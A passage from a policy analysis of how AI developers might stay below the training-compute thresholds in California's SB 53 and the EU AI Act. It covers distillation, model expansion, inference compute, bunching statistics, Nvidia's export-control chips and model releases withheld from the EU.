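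A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos call this model expansion and estimate that it saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The 76% comes from an experiment on an image model. The savings in the language-model experiments they list ranged from about 22% to 60%.

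They distinguish two possible loopholes. In the first, a developer keeps both the original run and the expansion below the threshold, but their sum exceeds it. SB 53's cumulative count covers this case, since adding parameters is plainly a "material modification", and they think the EU's count would too. In the second, the sum also stays below the threshold because expansion saves compute. With a 50% saving, a developer could spend 9 × 10^25 operations on a model that would otherwise have taken 1.8 × 10^26. No method of adding up compute can close this loophole, because the developer never used the operations it saved.

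One proposed remedy is a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or less than half of those figures if regulators want to be cautious, because equally capable models should be treated equally. But better data and training algorithms also save compute, and it is hard to see why a law should lower the threshold for one kind of efficiency and not the others. A regulator that applied the principle consistently would end up testing capabilities directly.

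### Moving compute from training to use

A developer can have a model do more work on each question instead of training it for longer, for instance by generating many answers and selecting the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per question can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The benefits usually level off beyond that, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per question can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

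The state laws and the AI Act don't count this computation, because their thresholds measure only training. Maldonado makes the same objection about reasoning models, which use much of their computation while answering. But the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length does count toward SB 53's threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. They start with a model that was trained with 10^24 operations and normally takes about 10^11 to use. If the developer raised the compute for use to 10^14, regulators would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26. (The paper raises it to 10^15, which is ten times too high for the conversion it applies.) They acknowledge that, for mathematics and coding, the conversion would cover so many small models that regulators would struggle to monitor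 them.

Another difficulty with the proposal is that customers often choose how much compute a model uses. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times and select the best answer with their own software. The same model might count as a frontier model for one customer and not for another, and its developer could not know this in advance.

Pistillo and Villalobos recognize that the expense makes this route unattractive for a popular product. The 200-billion-parameter model from the start of this section needs about 4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Writing a thousand drafts for each question raises this to 4 × 10^17. If users asked 100 million questions a day, the developer would need 4 × 10^25 operations to answer them, or two-thirds of the model's original training compute.

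Someone planning a cyberattack would need far fewer answers, and ten thousand would take only 4 × 10^21 operations. A developer could therefore find this route too expensive for the mass market but still sell the model to a few customers, and it could be dangerous in the hands of any one of them.

The table sets out how the current rules treat each technique.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | The three state laws | EU AI Act |
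|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No direct saving; splits training into stages | Count it, at least when one developer does all the training | Counts it; a modifier normally becomes a provider above one-third |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times; 2.5 times at equal performance | Do not appear to count the teacher's compute | Counts generating the data, but not training the teacher |
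| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Count both stages, but not the compute saved | Same |
| More compute in use | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per question | Do not count it | Does not count it |

### Looking at capability instead

The EU can still cover a model that stays below its compute threshold by any of these techniques, because the Commission can designate it. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and its criteria include the model's benchmark results and number of users. A distilled student that performed as well as its teacher would be a natural candidate. But designation is slower than a threshold because officials have to notice the model and make a case for covering it.

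A provider that contests the presumption submits its evidence with its notification. According to Maldonado, it must show that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model stays in the stricter tier. This is a poor route for arbitrage because it draws the regulator's attention to the model. But the provider supplies the evidence, so the Commission must be able to distinguish a weak model from a capable one that its developer did not test thoroughly.

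California once considered a capability test of its own. In May 2024, the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill, that also covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. *Legal Considerations* describes this test as protection against improvements in efficiency. After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly narrowed the definition by replacing the test with a $100 million cost floor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill later that year. SB 53 has no capability test either, and the California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among its amendments.

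The 2024 test would have covered distilled models, but because it was fixed at 2024 performance, it would eventually have covered ordinary models too, including many from small companies. The EU avoids this by comparing models with the most advanced ones of the day, although this makes it harder for developers to predict whether the rules will cover them.

### Why efficient training proves little about motive

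Pistillo and Villalobos show how a developer could stay below a threshold, but they do not identify one that has done so to avoid regulation. Such a case would be difficult to prove, because every technique that reduces training compute also saves money. At their price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a developer that achieves the same result with 10^25 saves around $90 million. Avoiding SB 53 is worth much less, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and the main duties are to write and publish documents. Labs would distil their models even without such a law. When OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, for instance, it had plenty of commercial reasons to do so.

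Better evidence would come from a developer that gave up money to stay below the threshold. For example, it might stop a run at 9.8 × 10^25 operations when more training would clearly have improved the product. Or it might pay for heavy computation on every question when a larger training run would have been cheaper over the model's lifetime. Even then, a chip shortage or a release deadline could explain the choice.

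Internal documents could help if they showed that the company had planned a larger run and reduced it because of the law. A memo that only mentions the threshold would not be enough, because any developer close to 10^26 operations has to track its total to know whether the law applies. Without documents showing such a change of plan, outsiders have to look for unusual clusters of models just below the threshold, as the next section does.

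### California's first review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology must finish its first annual review of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise the legislature, although Curl describes it as able to update the definition itself. Its review page sets out the current definitions and invites comments, but proposes no changes. The department said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026. As of August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports, showed the due date but no filed report.

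The department had reason to expect these gaps. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the state's draft frontier AI policy report, warned that efficiency gains and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete. Curl suggests that the department may need to count the teacher model's compute when deciding whether a distilled model is a frontier model.

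The most practical change would be to count the teacher's compute only when the same developer or an affiliate trained it, with a cost floor like New York's to exclude very small students. The statute favors simple tests that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. A lab that trained both models knows both totals before it releases the student, but when a company distils someone else's model, the company and the state may both have no way to find the teacher's total. The change would leave out companies that distil a competitor's model, but it would restore public reports on the distilled models that large labs release.

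The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. This may not help, because the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would have the same distillation gap. Its definition matches California's, according to Maldonado, who would rather have Congress direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

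There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and argues that legislators never intended to cover so many. A higher threshold would relieve developers whose models are no longer near the frontier. But if California raised it to 10^27 without counting teachers' compute or adding a capability test, a lab could train a considerably stronger student before the law required a report on it.

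In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Newsom published its own proposals for AI safety legislation. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists the main ones, and none of these would change the compute definition. One would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which differs from the compute used to train a particular model. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, a few weeks before the department's report is due.

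## Looking for avoidance in training-compute data

Outsiders rarely know why a developer trained a smaller model, so the best evidence that developers avoid a compute threshold would be a cluster of models just below it. Economists who study taxes and regulations have developed ways to measure such clusters.

### How bunching analysis works

If a country that taxes all income at 20% raises the rate to 30% on income above $50,000, someone who earns $50,001 pays ten cents more than before. If it instead charges a flat $2,000 to anyone who earns more than $50,000, someone who earns $50,001 ends up almost $2,000 poorer than someone who earns $50,000. Economists call the first kind of threshold a kink and the second a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews research on both. That research began with taxes and has spread to social insurance, education and regulation.

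The compute thresholds are notches, points at which a developer's duties jump. Under SB 53, a model brings its developer no duties until its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, when a whole set applies at once.

With the $2,000 charge, everyone who earns between $50,000 and $52,500 takes home less than they would at exactly $50,000. Those who can choose their income should lower it to $50,000, which creates an excess of taxpayers just below the line and a hole just above it. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studies this pattern in Pakistani tax records. A later version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, also uses the number of people who remain in the hole, where nobody gains by being, to gauge how many taxpayers cannot adjust their income or have not noticed the rule.

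To measure bunching, researchers sort the cases into bins and estimate how many each bin would hold if the threshold did not exist. They usually fit a smooth curve to the bins further away and continue it across the threshold. The excess mass is then:

B = sum of (observed count − expected count) over the bins just below the threshold

Researchers often divide the excess mass B by h, the expected count per bin at the threshold, to get the normalized excess mass b = B/h, as the online guide Method Atlas explains. If a bin is expected to hold 200 taxpayers but holds 500, then B is 300 and b is 1.5.

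An incentive to bunch does not always produce bunching. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) found clear bunching in American tax returns at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found some at the income where people start to owe income tax, and none at any other kink.

Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could explain the result for the self-employed, who may have changed the income they reported rather than the work they did. An AI developer could similarly bunch below the threshold by changing only which operations it counts. SB 53 does not clearly address the operations spent generating attempts during reinforcement learning. If the developer leaves them out, its total might fall from 1.05 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^25 without any change to the model.

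The best-known example from business regulation is in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and that the loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP, assuming that wages could not fully adjust. They had headcounts for thousands of firms, whereas anyone looking for the same pattern in AI has only a few dozen models and, for most of them, a rough guess at the training compute.

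### An example with nine models

In a hypothetical example, researchers group models by training compute into bins a quarter-decade wide, so the top of each bin is 10^0.25, or about 1.78, times its bottom. The bin just below the 10^26 threshold runs from 5.6 × 10^25 to 10^26, and the bin just above it runs from 10^26 to 1.78 × 10^26. Without any rule, developers would have released four models in each bin, but the researchers count eight in the lower bin and one in the upper.

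The excess mass is 8 − 4 = 4 models, so b is 1. Three models are missing above the threshold, which is close to the excess. We would expect this if developers shrank their models to avoid the rule instead of cancelling them.

Counts this small also vary by chance. If models arrive independently at a known average rate λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them:

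P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 4, the chance of eight or more models in one bin is about 5%, and the chance of one or none in the other is about 9%. If the bins are independent, the chance of both is about 0.5%. Seeing both would be fairly strong evidence of avoidance, provided the researchers had chosen the bins before looking at the data.

However, the result depends heavily on the expected counts. The largest training runs are the rarest, so the natural distribution probably slopes downwards. If the expected counts are six models in the lower bin and three in the upper, the two probabilities become 26% and 20%, and the chance of both rises to about 5%, ten times the earlier figure.

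The models also aren't independent observations. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods detect bunching too often when each person's or organization's numbers depend on those of earlier years. Several of the eight models could be successive releases from one lab using the same cluster of chips. Eight models from three labs provide closer to three independent observations than eight.

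For avoidance to produce a pattern this large, some developers would also have to accept noticeably less capable models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because a developer that cuts compute generally gets a less capable model. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a developer that had planned 1.144 × 10^26 operations could stop at 10^26 and raise its test loss by only 2%, the smallest change they consider detectable. But that range covers less than a quarter of the upper bin, so it would contain only about one of the four models expected there.

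If developers avoided the threshold only when doing so barely weakened their models, about one model would move below it, and no statistical test could detect that. For three to move, some developers would have to accept noticeably weaker models or make up the difference through distillation and similar techniques.

### When the error is wider than the bin

The example also assumed that researchers know each model's training compute, but for most commercial models they have only estimates. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of AI models, grades each estimate by its 90% confidence interval. The true value should lie within a factor of 3 for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. Even a factor of 3 spans almost two quarter-decade bins in each direction.

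Suppose a model in the middle of the lower bin, at 7.5 × 10^25 operations, has an estimate graded "confident". If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate has about a one-in-three chance each of landing in the correct bin, above 10^26, or too low. A model whose developer stopped at 9.8 × 10^25 has an almost even chance of appearing to be above 10^26.

The table applies errors of this size to the whole example, with four models in every other bin.

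| | Just below 10^26 | Just above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without a rule | 4 | 4 |
| True number of models | 8 | 1 |
| Average number after estimation error | 4.6 | 3.9 |

The pattern almost disappears, even though every developer in the example behaved as the theory of avoidance predicts. So a flat distribution in the available data is very weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the threshold.

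Errors this large are hard to escape. One way to estimate a model's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed they achieved in practice. Imagine that a lab used 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, for 100 days. Epoch AI puts the usual share for large runs at 30% to 50%. At 40%, the total is:

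25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 8.6 × 10^25

It would be 6.5 × 10^25 at 30% and 1.08 × 10^26 at 50%, so someone who knew the exact number of chips and dates could still not tell whether this was a frontier model.

Tax data can be blurred too. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers who cannot hit a threshold precisely, so their incomes scatter around it. A developer should have less trouble hitting its target because it can stop a training run at almost any point. The blur in AI data comes mainly from outside observers' imprecise estimates of training compute.

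### What Epoch's estimates show

Epoch AI has listed 33 publicly known models that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 operations. It gives a compute figure for 25 of them, which fall as follows into bins that each span a quarter of an order of magnitude.

| Estimated training compute | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 8 |
| 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 3.2 to 5.6 × 10^25 | 8 |
| 5.6 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 (GPT-4.5) |
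| 1.0 to 1.8 × 10^26 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^26 | 0 |
| 3.2 to 5.6 × 10^26 | 1 (Grok-3) |

Models do not cluster just below 10^26. The number of models per bin falls from eight to one before the threshold, probably because most labs could not afford more compute at the time. Much of the list dates from October 2023 to January 2025, when Executive Order 14110 was in force. If its reporting duty had led developers to stay under the threshold, some models released in those months should appear in the bin just below it, but none do.

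Epoch's list shows no gap just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where there are eight models. The list starts at 10^25, so it cannot show whether an unusual number of models fall just below. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but cannot rule out being above it, so the count on either side could change a great deal.

The newest models on the list date from the first half of 2025, before the EU's duties applied and California passed SB 53. The list is therefore useful mainly as a baseline for later comparisons. It has no models from 2026, when developers would have had the most reason to respond, and the leading labs now seldom publish the details outsiders need to estimate training compute.

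Epoch considers only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, and the two models nearest to 10^26 are not among them. It thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so the model could be on either side of 10^26. GPT-4.5 is now listed at 6.4 × 10^25, but CSIS, also using Epoch's estimates, had counted it among the models above 10^26. With so few models, one such revision could change the result of a test for avoidance.

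When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch may infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

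This method is especially unsuitable for detecting avoidance because it assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute. If a developer used distillation to match a 2 × 10^26-operation model using 9 × 10^25 operations, the method would tend to place the model above 10^26, and the test would miss a model it is meant to find.

Epoch's totals also differ from the law's because Epoch records fine-tuning separately, whereas SB 53 adds it to the main training run. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They would count only the main run, and they think the details matter little because the compute used for large models grows about fourfold each year. That is reasonable for deciding which generation of models a law should cover, but the details matter in a bunching test, where a 20% difference can move a model across the threshold.

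Epoch's work on compute thresholds does not include a bunching test, and it is not clear that anyone else has run one on AI models.

### Using Epoch's projections as the expected count

Researchers could get their expected counts from a forecast instead of fitting a curve to a handful of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes other models will be spread below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024. It draws the expected number of models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold.

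Epoch says that its projection ignores any effect of regulation on the number of models, which is a limitation in a forecast but provides the baseline a bunching test needs. But its range is wide. Epoch's middle scenario has about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, as Maldonado reported, while its conservative scenario has about 10 and its aggressive one about 80. If researchers found 15, they could not tell whether developers had held back because of the law or because investment had slowed. The choice of past years also matters, since taking the distribution from one unusual year instead of another can double the projected count.

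A shortage of models above the threshold could easily be mistaken for avoidance. The middle scenario projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but CSIS could find only three in May of that year. Some of the other seven may exist without a public compute estimate, and labs had also found a way to improve their models with less training compute.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the most prominent example of a lab reducing its training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that it was probably the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. Had OpenAI kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for its initial training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

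Epoch's explanation is about engineering and competition. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pre-training), then improve it with methods such as reinforcement learning (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that these techniques let a lab cut pre-training compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In its illustration, a lab could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of newer post-training.

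This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch says OpenAI had too little time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments and more specialized data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

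Epoch does not mention regulation, and the timing gives little reason to suspect it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. GPT-4.5 had come out that February, so OpenAI must have planned it while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The online notes *GPT-4.5* quote Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the team as "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant compute, the target was about 2.1 × 10^26 operations, ten times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and about twice the order's reporting threshold of 10^26. A company trying to stay below that threshold would be unlikely to have set such a goal.

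Epoch expected the reduction to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Its reasoning suggests a future test of the two explanations. If labs return to larger runs once they know how to post-train large models, engineering explains the dip. If they have the chips and techniques for larger runs but stay below 10^26 for years, the law becomes a more likely explanation.

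### Nvidia's chips for China

Avoidance can be much easier to see. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600.

Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, it told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". It later sold the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the transfer rate cut from 900 to 400. Both chips were lawful, so this was arbitrage, not evasion. They were still powerful enough for serious work, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

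Nvidia's avoidance could be recognized without statistics. The company published the specifications, sold the faster version in other countries and gave the export rule as its reason. The slower connection had no benefit for customers, so there was no other explanation for it. A smaller AI model, by contrast, is cheaper to train and run, so its developer can truthfully give cost as a reason for its size.

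Nvidia also stood to lose billions of dollars of sales in China, far more than a developer would save by staying outside SB 53's scope.

The government closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition on transfer rates, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a processing score of 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new rule's limits. Officials could respond within about a year because they could read the chips' specifications. California has no comparable information about models trained with just under 10^26 operations.

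### Records that would allow a real test

The EU will have the best official data, since providers must notify the Commission about models that reach 10^25 operations. These notifications could reveal a shortage of models just above the threshold but not an excess below it, because the provider of a model at 9.5 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify the Commission. Annex XI of the AI Act partly makes up for this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used, with an exemption for some open-source models. The AI Office can request these documents, and if it collected them for every model above, say, 3 × 10^24, it could run the test itself.

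The three state laws have no equivalent. Developers do not have to publish a compute figure even for models above 10^26, and a developer just below the line files nothing. A short confidential filing for any model above 5 × 10^25, giving only its total compute and how the developer calculated it, would provide most of the missing information.

Officials would also need a way to check the totals. Audited logs of the chips, hours and speeds involved would reduce the error from a factor of three to perhaps a few percent. Heim and Koessler point out that companies supplying the computing power can verify how much a developer used without revealing the developer's technical secrets. Comparing two sets of records can also expose discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion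 of exports, a difference consistent with chip smuggling. If a developer reported 9 × 10^25 operations and its cloud provider's logs implied 1.3 × 10^26, officials would have found either evasion or a disagreement about what to count.

Company-wide figures are too coarse to reveal avoidance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but a lab uses much of its capacity for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. GPT-4.5 probably cost a little under $500 million to train, so a 20% change in a run like that would not be noticeable in the company's total.

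With so few models, dated planning documents may be more useful than any distribution of training compute, because they show how much compute each model was expected to use. Labs often revise their plans, so one reduced run would be weak evidence of avoidance. But if auditors compared planned and final compute across thirty runs and found that the reduced runs tended to finish just below 10^26, chip shortages and deadlines would not explain the pattern well.

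*Bunching and Adjustment Costs*, a study of tax reforms in Cyprus, found that when the government created kinks in the tax schedule and later removed them, taxpayers were slow to move towards the thresholds and slow to move away. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI by looking at the bins around 10^26 before and after SB 53, and again if California raises its threshold. They should also check a level where no rule applies, such as 3 × 10^25. Bunching there would suggest that something other than law, such as a common size of chip cluster, produces bunching in general.

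Smaller developers may be more important to watch than the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, and a lab growing at that rate passes through the bin just below 10^26 in about four and a half months. If it stayed there for a year to avoid the law, it would fall more than fourfold behind its rivals in training compute, and its customers would probably notice before the avoidance could be detected statistically. A smaller developer that has only just reached that level of compute could stay there much longer without giving up as much.

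## Models withheld from or delayed in the European Union

The simplest way to avoid the EU's rules is to keep a model out of the EU. The developer doesn't have to change its training run or its ownership, but it gives up a market of about 450 million people. Companies have held models back from Europe dozens of times, so this route has a longer record than holding down revenue or training compute. But most of these cases concern data protection law, and many predate the AI Act's duties.

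### What a developer avoids by staying out

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the provider is based elsewhere, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page. A San Francisco lab therefore has to comply if it sells access to a single company in Lyon, but generally doesn't if it sells the same model only in the United States and Japan.

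According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Unless an open-source exemption applies, the provider must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to companies that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of systemic-risk models have heavier safety duties as well, but even the early notification to the Commission is required only for models "to be placed on the EU market".

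How much the public loses depends on the developer's obligations under US state law. A company above both state thresholds still has to publish a safety framework and model reports in California. But none of the three state frontier laws requires a copyright policy or a summary of training content, and the AI Office would receive nothing. A company below the states' compute threshold, like Tarn with its original model, would have no duties left.

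The Act's transition rules created the opposite incentive, to launch early. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission also treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If Tarn had launched a model in Paris in July 2025 and released a much stronger version a year later, it could argue that the August 2027 deadline also applied to the new version.

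### How a model can enter the EU anyway

A developer can bring a model under EU rules without having a sales office in Europe. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025, a developer places a model on the market when it first offers the model in the EU, paid or free, through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), a download, a cloud service, a chatbot website or a mobile app. A developer that offered Europeans only a free chatbot would still have the full set of duties for the model behind it. Models that a company uses only internally also count as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

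Another company can also bring a model into the EU market. Suppose Tarn sells its model only in North America, and a Canadian company builds it into an assistant for lawyers and sells the assistant in Spain. Under the guidelines, Tarn's model enters the EU market when the assistant does, and Tarn becomes the model's provider. Tarn can prevent this by excluding, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its use in products meant for the EU. The Canadian company then becomes the model's provider.

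On paper, this means someone always has to make the disclosures. But because the Canadian company did not train the model, it would have to summarize training content it has never seen and assess systemic risks without access to the model's internals. When a company modifies a model heavily enough to become its provider, the guidelines limit its documentation to the modification, but they set no such limit for a company that brings in an excluded model. The Canadian company would have to get the information from Tarn or leave Spain.

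The guidelines do not explain how a developer must announce that it is excluding a model from the EU market. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, or the Commission might also expect the developer to block European connections and cut off customers who ignore the ban. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive answer. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, suggests that the exclusion rule may let developers release models region by region, whether because of customer demand or to avoid compliance.

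European customers may also be able to use a model's output without the model entering the EU market. The Act applies to companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, meaning finished products built around a model, but Article 2 does not extend this rule to models. The law firm Freshfields points out that the duties of importers and distributors also cover only AI systems. If a consultancy in Boston used Tarn's model to write a report for a client in Paris, Tarn could argue that it had no disclosure duties. The Commission might disagree, since its example about internal work is broad enough to cover the consultancy's use.

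### What GovAI found in 375 releases

The best evidence on delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model was released later in the EU and the UK than in the United States, or never released there, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

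The researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

The 68 cases seem to combine the EU and the UK, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. If so, a model that was late in both would count twice. Even if regulation caused every UK case, it would still have caused about 30 of the EU's 41.

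Data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data, was the main regulatory barrier. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more trouble than text models. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as the primary cause. Companies also blame the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, according to the same article.

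The British figures help test this conclusion because the UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no AI Act. Unless companies treat Britain and the EU as one launch region, the AI Act can't have caused the British delays and could explain only the EU's excess over Britain, about 15 releases over eight years. GovAI offers another explanation for that excess, that EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

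Most of the delays did not keep Europeans from the strongest model of the day. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The model then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking based on many benchmarks, but its web app reached the EU 71 days after the United States. European developers could use the model through the API from the first day. Under the Commission's current guidelines, that API access would have placed the model on the EU market, so Anthropic could not have avoided the AI Act's duties by holding back the web app, even if they had applied in 2024.

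GovAI also found that delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or delayed it there. The AI Act's duties already applied by then, so this is some evidence that they were not causing companies to withhold or delay models. The evidence is limited because the Commission could not yet impose fines, and the AI Office had promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith during the first year.

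The study also has not been formally peer reviewed, and its claims about causes are inferences from company statements and press reports. A company that wants looser privacy rules has a reason to blame the current rules for a delay that an unfinished product would have caused anyway. The study covers only four large companies. A smaller developer with few European customers would lose less by leaving the EU market, and its decision would not appear in the data.

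### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Meta is the clearest example of a developer formally excluding the EU. In July 2024, it told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The terms for Llama 3.2, published that September, withheld rights to the multimodal versions from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 4 had the same exclusion in April 2025.

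Meta's choice of which models to withhold from the European Union does not fit an attempt to avoid the AI Act's systemic-risk duties, which would have meant holding back its largest models.

| Meta model | Handles images | Approximate training compute | Licensed to EU companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | No | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (September 2024) | No | Well below 10^25 | Yes |
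| Llama 3.2 11B and 90B (September 2024) | Yes | Probably below 10^25 | No |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Yes | 4.1 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^24 | No |

The figure for the 90B model is the least certain. Meta built it on a text model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, which by the usual approximation took:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

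The image training would have had to add almost 60% to reach the EU threshold.

Meta therefore licensed the one model in the table that was clearly above the threshold and withheld much smaller ones. The excluded models were the ones that handled images. This fits Axios's 2024 report that Meta was concerned about training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not about the AI Act. In June 2024, at the Irish data protection regulator's request, Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead with British users' posts that September, after talks with the UK regulator, and its licence for Llama 3.2 did not exclude Britain.

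The AI Act's duties had not yet taken effect, so Meta had less reason to avoid them than it would now. Meta might also have worried about having to publish a summary of its training images, although it kept releasing text models, for which the Act requires the same kind of summary.

The licence would have been a poor way to avoid the Act. It made an exception for end users of products that contained the models, so a company in Texas could build an app on Llama 3.2 and sell it in Berlin, while a company in Berlin could not build the same app. Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer can shift the provider's duties to someone else only if it also excludes the model's use in products meant for the EU. Meta's licence expressly allowed such products, so Meta would probably have remained the provider.

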